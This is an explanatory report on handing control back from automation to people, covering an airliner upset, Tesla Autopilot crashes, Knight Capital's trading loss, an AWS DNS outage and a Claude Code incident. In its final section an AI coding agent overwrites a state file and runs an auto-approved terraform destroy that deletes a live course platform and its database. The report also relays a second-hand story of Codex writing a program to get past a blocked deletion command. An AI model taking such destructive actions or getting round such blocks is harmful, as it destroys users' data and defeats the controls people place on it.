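The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot contributing. It considered fatigue, since the upset came at 2:14 a.m. Taipei time, but didn't think the evidence supported it. The Board mainly argued that the crew had more than three minutes to prevent the upset, and the two earlier flights support this. But it also found that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, and it cited research showing that people are poor monitors and need time to go from watching a system to controlling it. The captain therefore couldn't easily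 tell that he was running out of time to recover. The Board mentions no alert when the autopilot reached its limit at 10:13:43. An alert at that moment would have given him 67 seconds before the disconnection, with the wings still nearly level.

### Less than a second on the highway

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps it in its lane. It is a *Level 2* system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot repeatedly hit stationary vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to a more thorough stage, called EA22-002, which covered about 830,000 cars.

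The sub-second figure comes from the document that opened this stage, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). Investigators analysed 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and road maintenance trucks, all on controlled-access highways. The crashes injured 15 people and killed one. The document gives only an average, so some drivers may have had longer, and it doesn't explain why Autopilot disconnected in each case.

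A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 103 feet in one second. Its braking distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed and *a* is deceleration. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 23 feet per second squared, the car needs about 383 feet to stop, or 3.7 seconds' notice. With the same reaction time, an ordinary firm stop at 10 feet per second squared needs about 680 feet, or 6.6 seconds' notice. With one second's notice, this driver hits the obstacle before touching the brake. Even if braking this hard began the instant Autopilot disengaged, the car would still hit at about 52 mph.

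So a handback this short can't be meant to transfer the driving task. It could keep Autopilot from working against a driver who is already braking or swerving, or it could make way for automatic emergency braking, a separate function that intervened in about half of the 16 crashes. It could also be a side effect of the driver's actions or of the emergency braking.

### Why the drivers had not already acted

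The drivers had time to react before Autopilot handed back control. In the crashes for which NHTSA had video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car at 70 mph travels about 820 feet in that time, which is enough to stop without emergency braking. But in the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although every car recorded hands on the wheel.

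Most of these drivers got little warning from their cars. Forward collision warnings sounded in the majority of the 16 crashes, but only immediately before impact. Autopilot has separate alerts for drivers who seem inattentive. NHTSA found that only two drivers had received one in the five minutes before the crash, and that four of the 11 cars had given none since the driver last switched Autopilot on. A driver could avoid these alerts by keeping a hand on the wheel, even without watching the road.

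NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) found the same pattern in a larger set of crashes. It covers 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, killing 14 people. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where this could be measured, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact, though recognising that a vehicle ahead has stopped may take longer than seeing it. In 82% of 135 incidents with data on braking, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

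The same analysis also covers short handbacks in which the car returned only the steering. If a driver turned the wheel with enough force, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering it, and the driver may not have known. NHTSA identified 55 such crashes in its detailed review, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. These crashes resemble China Airlines 006 more than the frontal crashes do, because the car kept going normally for a moment and the driver had little sign that Autosteer was off.

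### The recall and the later inquiries

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of every US model with Autopilot, about two million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the remedy included larger alerts, stricter monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. It also added a setting that makes a steering override cancel the cruise control as well, so that the driver notices the car slowing and realises he has to steer. This setting directly addresses the half-returned task, but it was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers could switch it on or off while driving.

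NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024 and on the same day opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It had already found 20 crashes of cars with the remedy installed, nine of them frontal. NHTSA did not give the distance those cars had driven, so it is unclear whether the remedy reduced the crash rate. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found that the update had not changed when the warnings started. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

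Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disputed NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring in its defect notice but agreed to the recall, which added warnings. The notice acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse", wording that emphasizes the driver's misuse. Tesla also emphasizes the driver's role in Full Self-Driving, its more capable driver-assistance system. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the company has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times.

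### Who counts as in control

Futurism argued that the 2022 finding cast doubt on crash reports that appeared to clear Autopilot. If the system switches off just before impact, a company could truthfully say it was off when the car crashed. But NHTSA's finding doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to do this, and Tesla would gain little from it under the regulator's counting rules. NHTSA's 2024 letter to Tesla covers any crash in which the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, which at 70 mph is more than half a mile of driving.

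Tesla says the driver is responsible the whole time Autopilot is steering, so by its own account he doesn't become more responsible when Autopilot stops in the last second before a crash. Whether Autopilot contributed to the crash is a separate question that depends on the earlier seconds, when braking could still have helped and Autopilot was doing the driving. NHTSA holds that a driver's misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse. That seems right for these crashes, because drivers who passed the system's own test of attention still failed to react.

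NHTSA is also investigating late warnings in Full Self-Driving. In March 2026 it upgraded an investigation into how the system performs in fog, glare and dust, covering 3.2 million vehicles. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature as it prepares to sell* (2026) reports that NHTSA was examining nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly, and that Tesla had said three of them would not have happened with newer software. In its July *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for more information on whether the system can detect that its view is degraded and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond".

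## Knight Capital and AWS: half-finished automated changes left to engineers

Engineers who take over a failing software system usually have more time than a pilot or a driver, but it can be harder for them to see what state the system is in. In August 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software update reached only seven of its eight order servers. In October 2025 the cloud provider AWS lost the internet address of one of its main databases when two copies of the same program changed it at nearly the same time.

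Knight's engineers had to take over while the automation was still sending orders, so the state they inherited kept changing as they tried to understand it.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's trading, for itself and its customers, made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The main account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, described how Knight had broken the regulator's rules. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

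The failure began in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to exchanges. SMARS received a *parent order*, such as an instruction to buy 1,000 shares, and split it into smaller *child orders* depending on how many shares were available at each exchange. A program like this has to count the shares it has already bought, or it will keep buying after the parent order is filled.

An old SMARS feature called Power Peg did keep such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders after a parent order was complete, but nobody noticed because it was no longer in use.

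In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its developers wrote new code to replace an old feature, Power Peg, and reused that feature's *flag*, a yes-or-no setting that determines which code handles an order. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new feature on servers with the new code, but it still started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

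Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When trading opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession without counting the shares executed. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS.

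In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders. These led to more than 4 million executions (completed trades) covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That averages roughly 19,000 executions per parent order and 1,500 per second.

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. In another 74 stocks it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

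### What Knight's staff could see

The first sign of trouble was a set of 97 emails that one of Knight's internal systems sent staff from about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. They mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails concerned a separate group of orders, meant for trading before the official opening, but the missed installation had caused these errors too. The faulty server had not yet flooded the market, so copying the new code to it would probably have solved the problem. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the opening either.

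Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in the "33 Account", which held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control stopped orders when the account passed it. It also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring program relied on people to watch it, but it didn't display the limits, and its reports were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy.

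Knight's staff could see the fault's effects but not its source, although nearly all the evidence they needed was inside the company. They didn't know that one server differed from the other seven.

### Removing the code that worked

Knight had no written procedure for responding to such an incident, and its technology team looked for the fault while the system continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flag on incoming orders was still set to "yes", so those servers began running Power Peg too.

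| | Servers 1–7 | Server 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | New code. The flag starts the new feature and orders stop when complete. | Old code. The flag starts Power Peg and orders keep repeating. |
| After the removal | Old code. The flag starts Power Peg and orders keep repeating. | Unchanged |

The SEC's order doesn't record the time of this attempt, how many of the 212 orders reached Power Peg because of it, or what the engineers were thinking. They may have blamed the new release because the trouble began on its first morning. Rollback is a sensible response to that evidence if every server is running the new version and the old one is safe to return to. Neither was true at Knight, where the eighth server was already running the old version that the engineers put back on the other seven.

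Returning all eight servers to the old code would have made them consistent, but it would still have failed because orders would have carried a flag that the old code interpreted differently. A complete rollback also had to include whatever was setting the flag. Rolling forward, by installing the new code on the eighth server, needed only one change, but an engineer had to know that the server was different. The team could also have disconnected SMARS from the market before diagnosing anything. This would have interrupted legitimate orders too, but the team could have done it without knowing which server ran which version. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a system.

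Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a post on a blog about running large websites, warns against reading the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. A regulator compares a firm's conduct with its rules, so the order lists the checks that Knight lacked and leaves out what its engineers were trying to do, what pressures they faced and what they got right. Automated trading also had no independent investigator like the NTSB, which examined what the crew of China Airlines 006 could see. The warning matters most for the failed rollback, which looks reckless only to someone who already knows about the eighth server, and less for the figures and the account of how the accident happened, which don't depend on anyone's motives.

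### Why the trades stood

When SMARS stopped, Knight still owned the shares. A completed trade is an external effect because it involves another investor or firm, so Knight couldn't cancel it alone. The exchanges could cancel trades, but their rules gave them little discretion to do so.

Those rules were a response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the prices of many shares collapsed and quickly recovered. Exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the earlier level, but they chose this threshold after the event, which added to investors' confusion. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010) approved fixed limits instead. For an event involving 20 or more stocks, exchanges would generally cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price. An exception for computer malfunctions covered only the exchanges' own systems,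 not those of a firm like Knight.

Several commenters on the 2010 proposal thought cancelling trades was the wrong remedy. A firm may buy one investment and sell another to balance the risk. If an exchange then cancels one of those trades, the firm is exposed through no fault of its own. The commenters wanted exchanges to let mistaken trades stand and correct the price. The SEC approved the cancellation rule as a first step and said it would keep looking for improvements.

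NYSE's version of the limits was a trial due to expire on 31 July 2012, the day before Knight's failure. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2012) shows that NYSE filed on 20 July to extend it, partly because the older rules would have given NYSE more discretion than other exchanges had. Those rules set a minimum threshold of 10% for an event of this kind. Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, so under the older rules NYSE could probably have cancelled many more of Knight's trades.

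NYSE reviewed 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). It judged trades against each stock's opening price. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* lists the cut-off for each stock. The cut-off for the stock with the symbol WZE was $4.68, which implies an opening price of about $3.60, so a purchase at $4.60, 28% above the opening price, stood.

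Knight could still compensate for such a purchase by selling the share. But if the price had returned to $3.60 by then, it would lose a dollar per share. Knight's own orders had helped to push up many of the prices it paid, so it could expect to lose money when it reversed the trades. It lost about 7% of the combined value of its unwanted positions. A week after the event, Gandel (2012), in *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*, put the loss at $440 million, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million.

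Knight wanted the exchanges to cancel more of the trades, according to Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012), an advocacy group's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, refused to go beyond the rules. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* quotes her as seeing no good reason "to socialize the losses from their technology mistakes". Her refusal protected investors who had traded with Knight in good faith, though some of them had received better prices than they would have without the fault. It also meant firms knew in advance which mistakes an exchange would reverse.

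Knight's shareholders lost about 70% of their stake, and a group of firms led by Jefferies rescued the company. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty.

### Two updates to one address

Many AWS customers use the database service DynamoDB, and many of AWS's other services depend on it. To connect, a program first looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, to get a numerical address. If no address comes back, the program can't connect, even if the database is working.

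AWS uses software to update these records because they change constantly as it adds equipment or takes faulty equipment out of use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. The *Planner* writes plans that list which load balancers (systems that spread requests among servers) should receive traffic and how much each should get. The *Enactor* applies the latest plan to Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

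Late on 19 October 2025, in AWS's Northern Virginia region, two Enactors interfered with each other in this order:

1. The first Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in use, and began applying it to DynamoDB's various addresses. It ran into unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
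3. The second Enactor then started a routine clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor finally reached the main regional address and applied its old plan there, overwriting the new one. Its check was by then out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one. All the addresses for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

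Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when two processes run in a particular order. A lock prevented two Enactors from changing the same address at once, but it couldn't guarantee that the newer plan would be applied last. The clean-up treated an old plan as out of use and deleted it while it was live. A similar error occurred when an AI agent cleaned up after an interrupted deployment at DataTalks.Club.

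In a talk about the failure, Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained that the system builds each plan as a separate set of records and then points the public name at it (automatic transcript published by Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Engineers can test a new set before customers use it, and can roll back by pointing the name at the previous one. But deleting the live plan left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so a person had to repair them.

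After the outage, AWS engineers built a formal model of the system, a mathematical description that a computer can search for faults. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post about Howard's talk, reports that the original design did not have the race condition and that later, gradual changes introduced it. Checking only the original design would therefore have missed it.

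### The manual repair

DynamoDB's address disappeared from DNS at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. InfoQ (2025) reported that the failure affected most AWS services in the region, the company's most popular. AWS's engineers began investigating at once and took 50 minutes to identify the DNS records as the source.

Several things slowed the engineers down. So many alerts were going off that they took fifteen minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. The logs made the order of events hard to follow, and the records had long random identifiers that were hard for tired engineers to read late at night. Looking up DynamoDB's name didn't produce an error message either. DNS reported success but returned no addresses, and Route 53 was working normally throughout.

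By 1:15 a.m., AWS's first, temporary repairs had reconnected some internal services to DynamoDB and restored internal tools needed for the rest of the recovery. By 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure, engineers had restored all the DNS records. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as the outdated DNS answers they had cached expired.

Surfing Complexity praised Howard for describing what made the response difficult, but noted that his closing lessons didn't include how to design systems that are easier for people to diagnose. AWS and Knight both seriously lacked this kind of design. Parts of their systems produced output meant for machines, and people had to interpret it during the failures.

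### What stayed broken after the fix

Correcting the DNS records removed the cause of the outage but not its effects. Other services had been failing for more than two and a half hours, and some of their automation had reacted to the failure.

In EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, a program called DropletWorkflow Manager controls the physical machines on which the virtual ones run. It must renew a *lease* on each machine every few minutes, and renewal depends on DynamoDB. During the outage the leases gradually expired. Virtual computers that were already running continued to work, but AWS couldn't start new ones on machines whose leases had expired.

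When DynamoDB returned, the manager tried to renew a very large number of leases at once. The work took so long that the requests expired before they finished, and the system queued them again. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the manager can renew 100 leases a minute and works on all pending requests at the same time. Each request expires after five minutes. The manager would finish 200 requests in two minutes, but 5,000 would take 50 minutes, so all of them would expire and start again. Engineers call this *congestive collapse*. A system in this state doesn't recover by itself, even after the original fault is gone.

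AWS had no established procedure for this. After several attempts, the engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected parts of the manager, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

That exposed another backlog. Each new virtual computer needs network settings before it can communicate, and hours of settings were waiting to go out. For a time, customers could start computers that had no working network connection. The service that checks the health of load balancers added some of these computers too early, marked them as faulty, removed them and then added them again. The extra checks overloaded this service, which triggered an automatic response that took working equipment out of use. At 9:36 a.m. the engineers switched that response off, and the connection errors stopped.

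| Service | What remained after 2:25 a.m. on 20 October | When it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 (virtual computers) | Expired leases, then delayed network settings | 1:50 p.m. |
| Network Load Balancer | Automatic removal of working equipment, starting at about 5:30 a.m. | Errors stopped at 9:36 a.m., automatic response back on at 2:09 p.m. |
| Lambda (runs customers' code on request) | A component that had failed to restart, later a shortage of computers | 2:15 p.m. |
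| Redshift (data analysis) | Groups of computers stuck partway through replacement | 4:05 a.m. on 21 October |

While DynamoDB was unreachable, login credentials expired on some Redshift computers. Automation began replacing those computers, but EC2 couldn't supply new ones. The replacements stopped halfway, leaving the affected groups of computers unavailable to customers. AWS's operators restored the last group 25 hours and 40 minutes after repairing the DNS records.

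A backlog can outlast the fault that produced it. Suppose a service normally uses 80% of its capacity, stops for two and a half hours, and then has to do all the work that arrived in the meantime. New work still takes up 80%, so only 20% is free for the backlog, which takes ten hours to clear. If engineers turn away half of the new work, 60% of capacity is free and the backlog clears in about three hours and 20 minutes. AWS limited new requests in this way for hours, so some customers still had requests refused after the underlying systems had started to work again.

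After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also announced a limit on how much equipment a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, new tests of the lease recovery, and a limit on incoming work based on queue length.

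## DataTalks.Club: a stopped deployment and the cleanup that deleted production

In the AWS outage, a routine cleanup deleted a plan that was in use. A cleanup also caused the damage four months later at DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, stopped Claude Code partway through a deployment and told it to remove the resources it had just mistakenly created. By about 11 p.m., the agent had deleted the live course platform and its database, which held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

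Grigorev described the incident step by step in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Rootly's later interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds several facts and differs on a few small points.

### Configuration, state file and three commands

Grigorev managed his infrastructure with Terraform, a HashiCorp program that creates and changes cloud services. The user describes the *resources* he wants, such as a network, a server or a database, in text files called the *configuration*. Terraform keeps a separate *state file* that links each resource in the configuration to the real object Terraform created. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a server called "foo" in the configuration, which the state file links to the machine with the AWS identifier i-abcd1234.

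HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* describes the three main commands:

- `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the real objects that the state file lists, and prints the changes needed to make them match. It changes nothing.
- `terraform apply` makes those changes.
- `terraform destroy` deletes every object that the state file lists.

Both `apply` and `destroy` ask the user to confirm first, unless he has told Terraform to skip the question.

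Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. It doesn't search an AWS account for existing resources, so it treats any that are missing from the file as not yet created. Early prototypes had no state file and identified their resources by tags, but HashiCorp dropped this approach because some resources can't be tagged. By default, the file is stored on the user's own computer. HashiCorp's *State* warns that the user may lose it there and recommends shared online storage.

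Suppose a configuration describes one database, which is already running as database A. With the state file that lists A, `plan` proposes no changes. With an empty state file, `plan` proposes a new database, and `apply` creates database B. Both databases now exist, but the new state file lists only B. With the same configuration and the same command, `destroy` deletes B if the user runs it with the new file and A if he runs it with the old one.

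### A hundred resources instead of six

Grigorev was moving the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, from GitHub to AWS. He planned to do it gradually and switch the main domain to the new version only when everything worked.

Claude Code advised him to give the new site its own Terraform project. He added it to the course platform's project instead, so the two sites could share a private network and a *bastion host*, the machine through which an administrator reaches that network. He expected this to save $5–10 a month. The project's single state file already covered the development and live versions of the course platform, and with the new site added, it covered everything he ran.

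At about 10 p.m., working on a new laptop, he let the agent run `plan` and then `apply`. The agent told him it needed to create about 100 resources, when he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips requests for permission, so the agent was already applying the plan while he wondered about the number. He stopped it and asked why it was creating so much. The agent answered that Terraform had no record of any existing resources.

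The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. He had thought it was in S3, AWS's online storage, where any machine could have used it.

### Real and duplicate resources side by side

Grigorev stopped the agent early enough to protect production, but the agent had already created some of the new resources. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* states that Terraform does not automatically roll back a partly completed `apply`, so those resources remained. He was left with a working platform and an unknown number of duplicates in the same AWS account. The same configuration described both sets, so they probably looked much alike.

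The new state file should have listed the duplicates. On HashiCorp's forum, carrymec asked what remains after someone interrupts an `apply` (*How do I get interrupt execution results and then resume apply*). According to the reply, Terraform responds to one interrupt by stopping its current operations as soon as it can and saving a record of what it has created. A second interrupt makes it quit immediately, which may leave the record incomplete. Grigorev doesn't say how he cancelled or how many duplicates there were.

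With that record, `terraform destroy` was a normal way to clean up. In *Terraform Apply*, another forum user, Harish-0404, had planned 250 resources, but errors stopped the work after about 50. The reply recommended `terraform destroy` to anyone who wanted to remove those resources and start again. Grigorev could have run it at this point and deleted only the duplicates.

Unlike the pilots of Air France 447, he also had time. The duplicates were probably adding a little to his AWS bill, but they weren't harming the platform or its users, so he could have left everything as it was until the next morning.

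### How the state file changed during the cleanup

Grigorev asked the agent to use AWS's command-line tool instead of Terraform to work out which resources were new and which belonged to production. In the interview, he recalled telling it not to touch production, to delete only the new resources, and to show him the list first. He doesn't mention asking for a list in his original post. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them.

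Meanwhile, he archived the whole Terraform folder, including the state file, on his old computer and copied the archive to the laptop. He thought the cleanup had finished. He told the agent about the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones.

The archive was the right thing to supply. Its state file listed the production resources and the laptop's listed the new ones, so comparing the two would have separated production from the duplicates. But the agent unpacked the archive where it was working instead of in a separate empty folder, and the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing.

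The agent then gave up on deleting resources individually and proposed `terraform destroy`. It argued that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them with Terraform too would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. His timeline describes the command as "auto-approve", so Terraform didn't wait for confirmation.

He found out when he opened the course website and it didn't load. In the AWS console, where customers manage their services, he saw that the database, the private network, the server cluster, the load balancers and the bastion host were gone. He asked Claude where the database was, and Claude told him it had been deleted.

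| Moment | Production | Duplicates | State file in use lists | `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stop, as `apply` began | Running | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the stop | Running | Some | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | Running | Any not yet deleted | Production | Production |
| After the destroy | Gone | Any not yet deleted | Nothing | Nothing |

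The command deleted production and may have missed some of the duplicates Grigorev wanted to remove. The old state file didn't list the duplicates, so by Terraform's rules the command should have left behind any that the agent hadn't already deleted.

Replacing the file also changed which command was safe. While the new file was in place, Grigorev could roll back with `destroy`, but another `apply` would have created more duplicates. Once the agent put the old file in place, `apply` could have finished the deployment by adding the five or six resources he originally wanted, but the agent ran `destroy`, which had become the dangerous command.

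As with Knight Capital's rollback, the attempted fix did more damage than the fault. The stopped deployment left Grigorev with some unnecessary resources, but the cleanup took his platform offline for almost a day.

### The snapshot that the customer could not see

Grigorev stayed calm at first because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. But when he looked for snapshots, the saved copies of the database, the console listed none. AWS's event log showed that the 2 a.m. backup had run, but he couldn't open the backup or tell whether it was gone or only hidden.

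AWS deletes a database's automatic backups along with the database unless the customer asks it not to. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* reference page warns that these backups "can't be recovered", although snapshots made by hand survive. Terraform has the same default, according to GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*. Grigorev had been relying on automatic backups, and he said in the interview that this default was completely new to him, even though he teaches Terraform.

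Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that promises a reply within an hour when a live system is down. The plan adds about 10% to his AWS bill. If he spends more than $100 a month, that is more than he had hoped to save by sharing a network. AWS replied in about 40 minutes. Support staff confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but they found a snapshot on their side that didn't appear in his console. After a call of 40 to 60 minutes, they passed the case to an internal team.

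While he waited, Grigorev rebuilt the other parts of the platform fairly quickly with Terraform. The configuration described the network, servers and load balancers, so he could recreate them and merge several load balancers into one. It could also recreate a database, but not the students' answers, which he could restore only from a copy. He began to think about how to recover without one for a course then in its final modules, but he expected the loss to be permanent for the older courses.

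AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev created a new database from it and found 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers. If the snapshot was the 2 a.m. backup, it was already 21 hours old when the agent deleted the database, and anything students submitted in between would be missing. He doesn't mention a gap. He then had to delete an empty database he had created during the wait, without confusing it with the restored one.

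It isn't certain why AWS still had a copy. dsr12 (2026) posted Grigorev's account to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*. A commenter named otterley, who claimed to have worked at AWS for many years, called Grigorev extremely lucky because AWS promises customers that data they delete is really gone. Otterley suspected that support had found a *final snapshot*, which AWS takes by default just before deleting a database. But AWS keeps final snapshots for the customer, so Grigorev should have seen one in his console without help.

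AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* offers a more likely explanation. By June 2026 it advised anyone who had accidentally deleted a database to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". Like the reference page, it also states that customers can't recover deleted automatic backups. Both statements can be true if only AWS's staff can reach the copy. In that case the deletion worked like a soft delete, with a recovery window that the customer couldn't see or use without AWS's help.

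Customers can't rely on this, though. In *accidentally destroyed prod rds via mis configured terraform*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer site, re:Post, another customer had lost a live database in a similar way. According to one answer, AWS would have no hidden copy to restore if automatic backups were off and nobody had taken a final snapshot. Grigorev had nightly backups before the deletion, but when he opened his support ticket, he couldn't have known whether a copy still existed or how long AWS would keep it.

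### What the later safeguards would have changed

Grigorev added some safeguards while he waited for AWS and added others afterwards. Most make deletion harder or recovery easier. A few would have changed what he inherited when he stopped the agent, or what he knew before the cleanup.

| Safeguard | What it addresses | Likely effect on 26 February |
|---|---|---|
| State file in S3 | Handback | The new laptop would have used the right file, so there would have been no duplicates |
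| Separate Terraform project for the new site | Handback | Stopping the deployment would have left only the new site's resources to clean up |
| Grigorev reviews every plan and runs the commands himself | Handback and deletion | He would have questioned the 100 resources before creating any, and could have seen the database in the list for `destroy` |
| Deletion protection in Terraform and in AWS | Deletion only | AWS would have refused to delete the database |
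| Backups that Terraform doesn't manage, with older versions kept in S3 | Deletion only | He could have restored the data without AWS's support staff |
| Nightly test that restores the latest backup | Deletion only | He would have had a working copy, less than a day old |

The nightly test checks that the backup can be restored, which he had previously assumed. About an hour after the 2 a.m. backup, a program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program runs a simple query to confirm that the database works, then switches it off so that he pays only for storage. A successful query is better evidence of a usable backup than a log entry, which was all he had on the night of the deletion.

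Deletion protection would probably have saved the data, but not necessarily the platform, since Terraform could still have deleted the network and the servers. AWS turns this protection on by default for databases created in its console, but Grigorev had created his through Terraform and enabled the protection only after the incident. He acknowledges that anyone with sufficient access can also turn it off.

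Moving the state file to S3 removes the cause of the duplicates but doesn't make `destroy` safer. If Grigorev had kept both sites in one project and stored the correct state file online, every `terraform destroy` in that folder would have included production. To delete only the new resources after a stopped deployment, he would have had to name them with the `-target` option described in HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*. A separate project avoids this because its state file never includes the course platform. Claude Code had recommended a separate project at the beginning, and Grigorev set one up after the incident.

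The two projects still share an AWS account, because he works alone and doesn't want the extra administration. He accepts that a larger team should use separate accounts, so that an agent working on a test system can't reach production. He doesn't trust bans on particular commands. He mentioned a post about a user who had blocked OpenAI's Codex agent from running a deletion command, and Codex wrote a short program that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates why he now puts more weight on what an agent can access.

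### Whose mistake it was

Grigorev blames himself. He ignored the agent's advice about separate infrastructure, let it run all three Terraform commands, and never fully tested his backups. He also saw the `destroy` command and didn't stop it. In the interview he again said that Claude was not to blame, and that the problem was a process that let it reach production.

Many of the programmers on Hacker News agreed, some of them harshly. One pointed out that `plan` and `apply` are separate steps so that the user can check the plan first, and that Grigorev looked at it while `apply` was already running. This is a fair criticism of the first half of the evening. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Claude Code has settings that make it ask before it acts. Grigorev had chosen a mode that skipped these requests. Anthropic hadn't responded to Nolan's request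 for comment when the article appeared.

The criticism fits the `destroy` command less well. Grigorev knew what it does with a production state file. He said that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked that file into the working folder and then run `destroy`. He offered this as a reason for blaming himself, but it also shows that he didn't know the state file had changed when he let the command run. The agent was in a much better position to know, because it had made the change.

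The agent's argument for `destroy` should also have prompted a check. It reasoned that because Terraform had created the resources, Terraform should remove them. But Terraform had also created production, so the argument gave no reason to think the command would affect only the duplicates. The agent could have run `terraform plan -destroy`, which lists everything the command would delete without changing anything, and seen production in the list.

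The agent had advised Grigorev to keep the two projects separate, and by his account he had told it which one was production. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* compares the agent to a junior administrator who can't be expected to understand what a second website means. That would be a good defence if the agent had known nothing about the course platform.

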